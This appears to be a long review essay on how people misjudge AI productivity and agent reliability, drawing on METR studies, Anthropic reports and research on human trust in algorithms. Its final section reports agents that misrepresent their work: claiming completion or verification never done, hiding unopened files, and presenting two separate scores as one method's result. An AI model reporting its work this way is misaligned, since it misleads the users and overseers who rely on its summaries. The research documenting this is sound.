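Participants predicted well how long the tasks would take without AI, but with AI the tasks took about twice as long as they expected. The actual time saved was small enough to be due to chance. Participants spent an average of 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds reading and using the answers, and they may have overlooked much of this work when predicting the time with AI. They expected less from human help, predicting that a highly intelligent person would save them only about 11 seconds.

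On the easy tasks, people took 60 seconds by hand and 70 with AI. Participants in the AI group had to send the chatbot at least one prompt, even for a simple sum, so this comparison tests compulsory use. In another of the studies, 498 people could choose whether to use AI for each task, and they still used it on 38% of the easy ones. When Yu and colleagues asked a separate group in advance how they would prefer to do these tasks, the group chose AI for only 20%.

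In the study that compared predictions with results, AI reduced mental effort by less than people expected. They predicted a reduction of 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and the actual reduction was 0.62. They accurately predicted the effort of working with AI but overestimated the effort of working without it.

The third study tested whether experience corrects these errors. Its 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks by hand, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand. Those who had started by hand used AI no less than the questionnaire group, so the difference seems to come from the early use of AI.

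Using AI also made people's estimates worse. Participants generally agreed that the easy tasks were faster by hand, but those who had started with AI agreed less. Yu and colleagues had participants rate this on a seven-point scale, so we don't know by how many seconds their estimates changed. They also measured it within a single session, and people may have kept using AI out of habit. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that some experience with AI is enough to correct a false belief about it.

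The ten-second loss is unlikely to carry over to agents that work for hours, because a minute spent writing a prompt is small by comparison. But a user who forgets to count her own work could still misjudge how much time an agent saves. The more the agent produces, the longer she may need to read and check its output.

### Speed and value

Professionals who use current tools report much larger gains. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

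Working three times as fast means tasks take 67% less time, well beyond the 38% at the favourable end of METR's interval for the returning developers. Exaggeration doesn't explain all of the difference, because the survey covered different people and somewhat later tools, and the experiment probably understates the saving. Some of the difference also comes from which tasks people count.

METR illustrates this with an academic who works 40 hours a week and used to spend them all on experiments. She now spends 36 hours on experiments and four using AI to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she works 156 / 40 = 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If it is worth as much to her as six hours of experiments, she now produces (36 + 6) / 40 = 1.05 times as much value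 as before.

Both figures are correct, but only the second measures her gain. When she decides whether to delegate the next website, she should count what it is worth to her, not the hours she would never have worked. METR suspects that when survey respondents estimate how much AI speeds them up, they often count the full time it would have taken to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

People also find it hard to estimate value. If a worker would need two months without AI to match what she now delivers in one, she would produce half as much value in a month without it. METR asked the question both ways, and the answers often didn't match. METR had also expected a larger difference between answers about speed and answers about value.

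METR looked closely at the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's impression of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing a great deal of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

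METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have lowered their estimates, either to a more accurate level or too far. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff's estimates are more accurate. The difference between groups may also partly reflect who replied. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed did so, compared with a much larger share of its staff and their contacts, so the outsiders who answered may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

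The median respondent thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The developers in that trial also thought that AI was helping them, and they were wrong. However, the survey's respondents did other kinds of work and may be right about themselves.

### Self-reports compared with records of work

Surveys have tended to show larger gains from AI than experiments. But METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI may explain part of the difference. Records of what people produce are more recent and don't depend on memory, but they raise the same problem of how speed relates to value.

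In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much its model Mythos Preview had increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, but The Decoder reports that the company thought the true figure was a bit lower, citing METR's research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

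Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates how much more research eight times as much code could represent. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output grows by a factor of

U = M^β

where M is the growth in code and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. The model assumes that AI doesn't help with anything else. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

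The true figure may be lower, because AI often writes more lines to do the same thing. Kwa takes a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial that AI code is 1.83 times as long, which would mean useful code has grown only 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code the most, that growth roughly doubles research output. Researchers may also write programs they would not have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project, or write more code because they enjoy it. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. This is lower than the employees' median answer, but it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

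Some of the largest data sets on the software industry come from vendors. Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, has published automatic activity records from 22,000 developers. According to Michels and colleagues, these records show that individual gains persisted in 2026, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. They report that code-review time rose by 441%. In 2025, most developers in DORA, a large industry survey, said that AI made them more productive, while Faros recorded a steep rise in the time code spent in review.

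Faros has a commercial interest in showing companies such problems, and its records don't prove that AI caused them. But the records suggest how a developer could judge her own time savings correctly and still overestimate the team's. If an agent saves her two hours of writing but her colleagues spend three more hours reviewing the result, she notices the time she saved, although the team has lost an hour overall.

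An estimate can also be too high because it leaves out failures. Anthropic estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in US labour productivity. The Decoder reports that the estimate fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after Anthropic accounted for how often Claude fails at tasks.

### When AI helps more than people say

In August 2026, Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR also read a private version, which was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more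 informative than "less than two".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's, so the error was more in the public report, which understated the acceleration, than in the company's own judgement.

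METR also spent 11 weeks investigating how fast Anthropic was progressing. It examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and that the estimated factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

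In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The gap between this figure and a factor of 2 doesn't by itself show that they overestimated, because the factor of 2 refers to overall progress rather than individual speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

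Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If better methods account for the whole acceleration, they must improve more than twice as fast as before, and Cotra assumes two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers get faster, they must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is a speedup of about ten times.

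The staff's answer of 12 may therefore be close to the truth, or the agreement may be a coincidence. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Outside experts had also expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR had more reason than most to distrust claims that AI saves time, since its own trial had shown how wrong they could be. But an estimate that was suitably cautious for early 2025 tools can be much too low for late 2026 tools.

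## How people judge an agent from the results they have seen

Users have typically seen their agent do perhaps a dozen tasks and must guess how it will do on the next one, which is usually a little different. The guess can be wrong because a dozen results are a small sample, or because the new task is harder for the agent than it looks. Researchers have studied such guesses mostly with chatbots and forecasting models, rather than with agents that work alone for an hour.

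### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule that people follow here the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

After seeing how a model answers one question, a person can estimate the probability that it will answer another correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may raise her estimate for school maths but not for Japanese literature.

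To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot survey, most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in stages, and after each stage they trained a small language model to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. The 18,972 examples they collected show how people generalize when they do, but people changed their estimates more often in this survey than they would have with random pairs.

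People generalized in a fairly regular way. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, the small model identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right. On average, the model predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate and a 32% chance that a right one would.

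If people choose a model's tasks by generalizing, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and nothing else, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the single-variable kind, which students learn first. Suppose a user has ten questions of each type. She correctly judges that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it those ten questions and gets ten right answers. The second model seems good at all maths, so she gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If a wrong answer costs c times as much as a right one is worth, the first model is worth 10 to her and the second is worth

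20 − 10c

The more capable model is therefore worse for her whenever c is greater than 1. If c is 9, it costs her 70.

Vafa and colleagues then measured how well people's expectations fitted the actual answers of eight models. The score for each question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's estimate, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 represents someone who uses the model whenever she is at least 50% confident in it, and an α of 99 someone who wants to be 99% confident. At 50%, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.466. At 99% the order reversed, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for Alpaca.

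The researchers divide each model's total by the highest it could have reached, so at 99% the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions the model gets wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for all eight models, and only a point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. The division also removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes. The reversal therefore suggests that people were slightly worse at foreseeing GPT-4's errors, but not that using GPT-4 would have done more harm in total. The estimates also came from the small language model's predictions of how people would generalize from a single answer, and nobody in the study delegated anything.

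The eight models are now obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Qi and Wang (2026) derive a similar effect mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each AI-assisted project. If she overrates the AI, she puts in too little effort, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint results worse. If she underrates it, a more capable AI still improves the results, but by less than it could. The derivation shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

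### Judging AI by what people find hard

In the calculus example, the user goes wrong because she expects a model that can do something hard to manage something easier. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason this way. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test to adults online, and measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, and its failure rate was about a fifth both on problems people found easy and on those they found hard.

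Another 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems and received small payments for accuracy. Their average estimate was about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. They overrated ChatGPT on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection.

Projection makes sense when people judge other people. Suppose a strong student fails 2% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, and a weak student fails 20% and 90%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem but less than twice as likely to fail a hard one, so failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of a weak student. Similarly, solving a hard problem is much better evidence of a strong student than solving an easy one. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI whose failures are unrelated to how hard people find a problem.

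Participants judged ChatGPT much as they would a student. Each participant estimated its performance on one problem, then saw how it had done on another and could revise the estimate. Dreyfuss and Raux's regressions imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

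In another of their experiments, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% ended up giving it every problem, and 73% found the best policy.

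The 60 results gave each participant little evidence about the choice that mattered, because only 30 came from easy problems. If she gave half of those to the AI and half to people, the AI would do better by luck about one time in six. Giving every problem to the AI was also only slightly worse than the best policy. On ten easy and ten hard problems, it solves 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy.

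Projection can also lead people to avoid a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux worked with a parenting website whose chatbot usually gave useful advice but sometimes answered the wrong question. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of these wrong answers, all equally useless. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is a strange one. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones.

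How hard people find a task may be a better guide to newer models than it was to ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date. *HUME* (2025) compares people with language models on 19 combinations of a text task and a language. The rank correlation between human scores and the models' average scores was 0.52, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relationship. For GPT-5 alone it was 0.47. People who judge a model by what humans find hard will therefore be right more often than chance, but will still sometimes be wrong. For example, on one question in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quiz questions, 67% of people gave the correct answer, "lantern", while a model answered "torch".

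This unevenness is usually called jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it is reliable. Mira, the programmer who was calibrated but couldn't pick out bad fixes, had the same problem.

### Does it matter which tasks the AI fails?

If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, a tool that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered test of this with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a line, and the more complex ones had up to seven boxes, with forks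 in some diagrams. Depending on the participant, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. A random price determined whether they could use it, and they paid that price rather than their bid, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. The last column of the table shows what that chance would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen.

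| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Value at the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less when they saw more errors, as Anthis and colleagues had expected. But those who saw errors on easy tasks bid $0.23 on average and those who saw errors on hard tasks bid $0.25, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.161). Task difficulty could still have a modest effect, perhaps as large as that of two more errors.

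Errors on easy tasks lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is in general more than errors on hard tasks did (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues also found that, among participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy tasks bid less than those who had seen five on hard tasks.

They suggest that people can accept a strange pattern of errors as long as they can see it. In this experiment the pattern was equally easy to see in both groups, since the tool failed on the simplest diagrams in one and the most complex in the other. Average bids could also hide learning, because a participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones. Dreyfuss and Raux had also found a weaker effect of difficulty after failures than after successes, and Anthis and colleagues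 varied only the failures. The evidence for projection is therefore good when people state their expectations, but weak when they decide how much to pay for a tool that has failed.

The bids also changed much less than the tool's record did. Between one error and five, the tool's value at the observed success rate falls by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6. Some caution is reasonable, because ten results are too few to establish the success rate. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted they could do it well. Still, if people's use of a tool generally responds this weakly to its performance, they will keep giving a very unreliable tool more work than its record justifies.

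### One ability or many

A user whose agent writes good code may assume that it also writes good contracts. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied such assumptions in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and another player's. The other player was an AI for some participants and a person for others, and the researchers matched the two for accuracy on each topic. Two thirds of the participants then saw the true scores.

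Participants without this feedback thought the AI had beaten them by an average of 3.0 questions per set, and another person by 0.8. Feedback brought the estimates closer to the truth within four to six sets, after which they changed slowly. Even after all the feedback, participants rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Participants also expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together. Scores on different topics were about as closely related for the AI as for human players, but participants assumed a much stronger relationship for the AI. When they learned that a weak AI did worse overall than they had thought, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though their estimates for maths and video games were already too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

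In the pilot survey of Vafa and colleagues, most pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. This does not contradict Kelly's results, because participants in the pilot saw only a single answer, and a random pair might combine a television comedy with arithmetic. One good answer about a sitcom tells people little about an AI's arithmetic. Kelly's participants saw whole sets of scores, and a long record in one field can shape people's view of the AI as a whole.

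The trivia experiment used online workers and pre-2023 language models, but people who work with agents every day may have learned to expect more uneven performance. If they haven't, they will delegate too much in an agent's weak areas and too little in its strong ones, even when they know its average reliability.

### When mistakes put people off

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts with the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their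 bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw the model's forecasts alongside a person's, and for 610 of them the model did better. This group was still among the least likely to bet on the model. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw, even those who had seen the model outperform the person were clearly less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference could have been due to chance.

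The aversion cost people money. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts. In two studies about airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own forecasts fail did not consistently lower people's confidence in themselves.

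Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm simply averaged other people's estimates. The measure was

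weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight someone gives to advice is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she adopts it completely. If she guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds and the advice is 163, a weight of 0.45 moves her guess to 152 and a weight of 0.30 moves it to 149.

| What participants estimated | Number of participants | Weight on advice "from an algorithm" | Weight on advice "from people" |
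|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In another experiment, some participants could choose their adviser, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

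The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. As Logg and colleagues point out, the people in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see the algorithms make mistakes.

People's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's. It also weakened among experts, as national security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data on medical care and found that people preferred a human provider only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and preferred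 the AI when they knew that it performed better.

The developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using AI even though they were experts and rejected most of its suggestions, which, by these findings, should have made them averse to it. One possible reason is that visible errors put people off less when each one seems to do little harm. The developers could throw away a bad suggestion, while Dietvorst's participants had to commit to the model for every forecast that counted.

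### What fifty successes prove

Even someone with none of these biases learns less from a run of successes than it may seem. If an agent fails at a rate q and its failures are independent, the probability that it completes n tasks without a failure is

(1 − q)^n

An agent that fails on about 5.8% of tasks has a 5% chance of completing 50 in a row without a failure. Fifty successes in a row therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 6%. With one failure among the 50, that limit rises to about 9%. For n tasks with no failures, the limit is approximately 3 / n.

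The number of successes a user needs to see depends on the stakes. In the earlier examples, the threshold for delegating was a success rate of 0.67 when failures were less serious and 0.90 when they were more serious. Eight runs without a failure are enough to establish, at 95% confidence, that an agent meets the lower threshold, and 29 are enough for the higher one. A threshold of 0.99 requires 299. Few users will see that many comparable results before the next update changes the agent. And if the 50 tasks were all small repairs, they are little evidence of how the agent would handle a redesign.

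The calculation also assumes that she notices every failure. In practice, she counts any failure she misses as a success. If she notices only a share d of the failures, the probability that n results all look right is

(1 − d × q)^n

The table shows the highest failure rate that a seemingly flawless record leaves open at 95% confidence.

| Seemingly flawless runs | She notices every failure | She notices half | She notices a quarter |
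|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | 100% |
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 4% |

If a person notices a quarter of an agent's failures, ten results that look good don't even rule out that the agent always fails. All ten failures of such an agent would go unnoticed about 6% of the time.

More experience makes a user less uncertain about an agent's success rate, but it doesn't correct the error caused by failures she misses. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and she notices only one in four of its failures, it will seem to succeed about 94% of the time, however many tasks she gives it. That is close to the mistaken belief of 95% in the earlier examples. She can reach it without any bias, by counting the results as they appear to her, often first in the agent's own summary. An equally reliable agent whose failures are all obvious, such as programs that crash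 at once, would seem to succeed only 75% of the time, and she might drop it in favour of the one whose failures are harder to notice.

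## How an agent's own report of its work shapes the user's judgment

When an agent has worked for an hour, users usually start with the summary it wrote and rarely read the full log of what it did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that users must currently either rely on this report, which may be wrong, or inspect the log themselves. If they rely on the report, their estimate of the agent's reliability depends partly on how convincing its summaries are. The agent correctly told the programmer with the tax fault that all tests had passed, but it did not mention that no test covered foreign orders.

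### Claims of success and admissions of failure

Agents' reports of their own work seem to err mostly by overstating success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build, improve and edit other agents, and compared their reports with the record of what they had done. Among the final reports on agents they had built or improved, nine contained claims that the record didn't support, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. In 21 other reports the agent admitted that it had failed or only partly finished, and the record contradicted none of them. *MCAIR* (2026) examined successful runs and found none that ended with the agent reporting failure.

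Some of the false claims were about testing. In four of the nine reports in *AgentSWE*, the agent wrote that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never been run. The edited agents also had to report on their own actions, and in 13 of 33 runs at least one of their claims conflicted with the logs.

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, some with planted defects. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one assigned file unopened. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. The runs with false claims were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent opened every file.

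This pattern makes an admission of failure much more informative than a claim of success. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, always reports its successes, and reports a share m of its failures as successes too. The chance that a reported success is real is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

The table shows three agents that each admit one failure in four, so m is 0.75.

| Actual reliability | Tasks the agent reports as successful | Chance that a reported success is real |
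|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 92% |
| 75% | 94% | 80% |
| 40% | 85% | 47% |

A difference of 50 percentage points in these agents' actual reliability shrinks to 13 in their reports. A user who counts reports will therefore find it hard to tell the agents apart, which benefits the least reliable one most.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may complete its task and still misdescribe what it observed, what a file contains or why the solution works. The user then has a correct fix but a false idea of how it works, which may mislead her when she next changes that code.

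### Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed

Most summaries don't give a probability of success, but a user can ask for one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested how good such estimates are. They had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems that typically require changes to several files. A second copy of each model then estimated the probability of success. It could read the project's files but couldn't run the tests.

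The researchers asked the second copy for estimates at several points. Before the task, it saw only the problem and the project. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it judged whether the finished change was correct. In another version of this last step, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
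|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. In estimates made after the task, Gemini had the largest gap, with a predicted success rate of 77% and an actual rate of 22%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%.

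The estimates were also poor at separating good work from bad. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 after the task, and slightly higher before it, between 0.53 and 0.64, despite having less information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may distract a model from how hard the problem is. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the task, on the grounds that an agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, which was wrong.

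Estimates of success made during a task usually fell as the work went on. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, below its actual success rate. The estimates fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure.

Instructing the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the methods used before or after the task. Kaddour and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean estimate and the actual success rate in each band, weighted by the number of estimates in the band, with zero being perfect. The instruction reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Some estimates during the task had even lower errors, such as 0.19 for Claude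 at the halfway point, because Claude's average estimate was falling and happened to be near the actual success rate by then.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs seems to work because a model asked whether a change is correct mostly looks for signs that it is. In one task, an agent added a single line so that a library website would show an extra identifier, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had found the line reasonable and given it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still drop the identifier before displaying the result, and had given the change a 25% chance.

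For GPT, however, the instruction only made the estimates more pessimistic. They fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so they were no more useful for deciding which changes to check. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to fit the known results reduced the calibration error to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed tasks than on successful ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, but this difference could be due to chance.

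A user who knew each model's average success rate would have done better to rely on it than on any of these estimates. Using that average as the estimate for every task gives a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The estimates made after looking for bugs scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Like Mira, she could not have picked out the bad fixes, but she would have known how common they were.

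A second opinion from a different model may not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the task about whether an agent would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own solutions and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% in GPT's solutions and 72% in its own. The models' overconfidence therefore isn't just a preference for their own work.

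These models are about a year old, and the tasks were hard for them. A model that predicts a 77% chance of success on most tasks looks overconfident when it succeeds 22% of the time, but would look underconfident on simple repairs that nearly always succeed. The size of the overestimate will therefore vary with the model and the task.

### Research agents that overstate their results

An agent has more room to overstate its work in research than in a bug fix, because a research result may depend on dozens of experiments that the user never sees. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent machine learning papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent one that beat the older methods. An agent running GPT-5 did this in 1 of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the original paper's method, so a user who saw only that run would have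 greatly overestimated the agent's reliability.

The researchers read the logs and found that agents often expressed more confidence than their results justified. One agent was training a simulated robot with the help of artificial data. The program that should have generated the data never produced any, but the agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. It made statements like this after changing the code or starting a job, not after testing anything.

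Another agent checked a training log at least six times after the log had stopped growing, and noticed that its timestamp was not changing. The agent decided that the computer was probably slow to write the file, and kept waiting. The training had crashed about eight hours earlier. This agent seems to have misled itself, so even an honest report from it would have been wrong.

A third case is harder to excuse. An agent needed a system that could find the caption for a picture and the picture for a caption. One version scored 79.0% at finding captions but 0.1% at finding pictures, and another scored 79.3% at finding pictures but 0.1% at finding captions. The agent reported the two high scores together, as if a single method had achieved both. Garikaparthi and colleagues discovered this when they verified the results. Their examples come from more than 35 runs and don't show how often agents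 do such things, but they show that a report can be false even when its measurements are real.

Newer models also overstated their results in a test by the research group Epoch AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. It compared their results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's brought no improvement.

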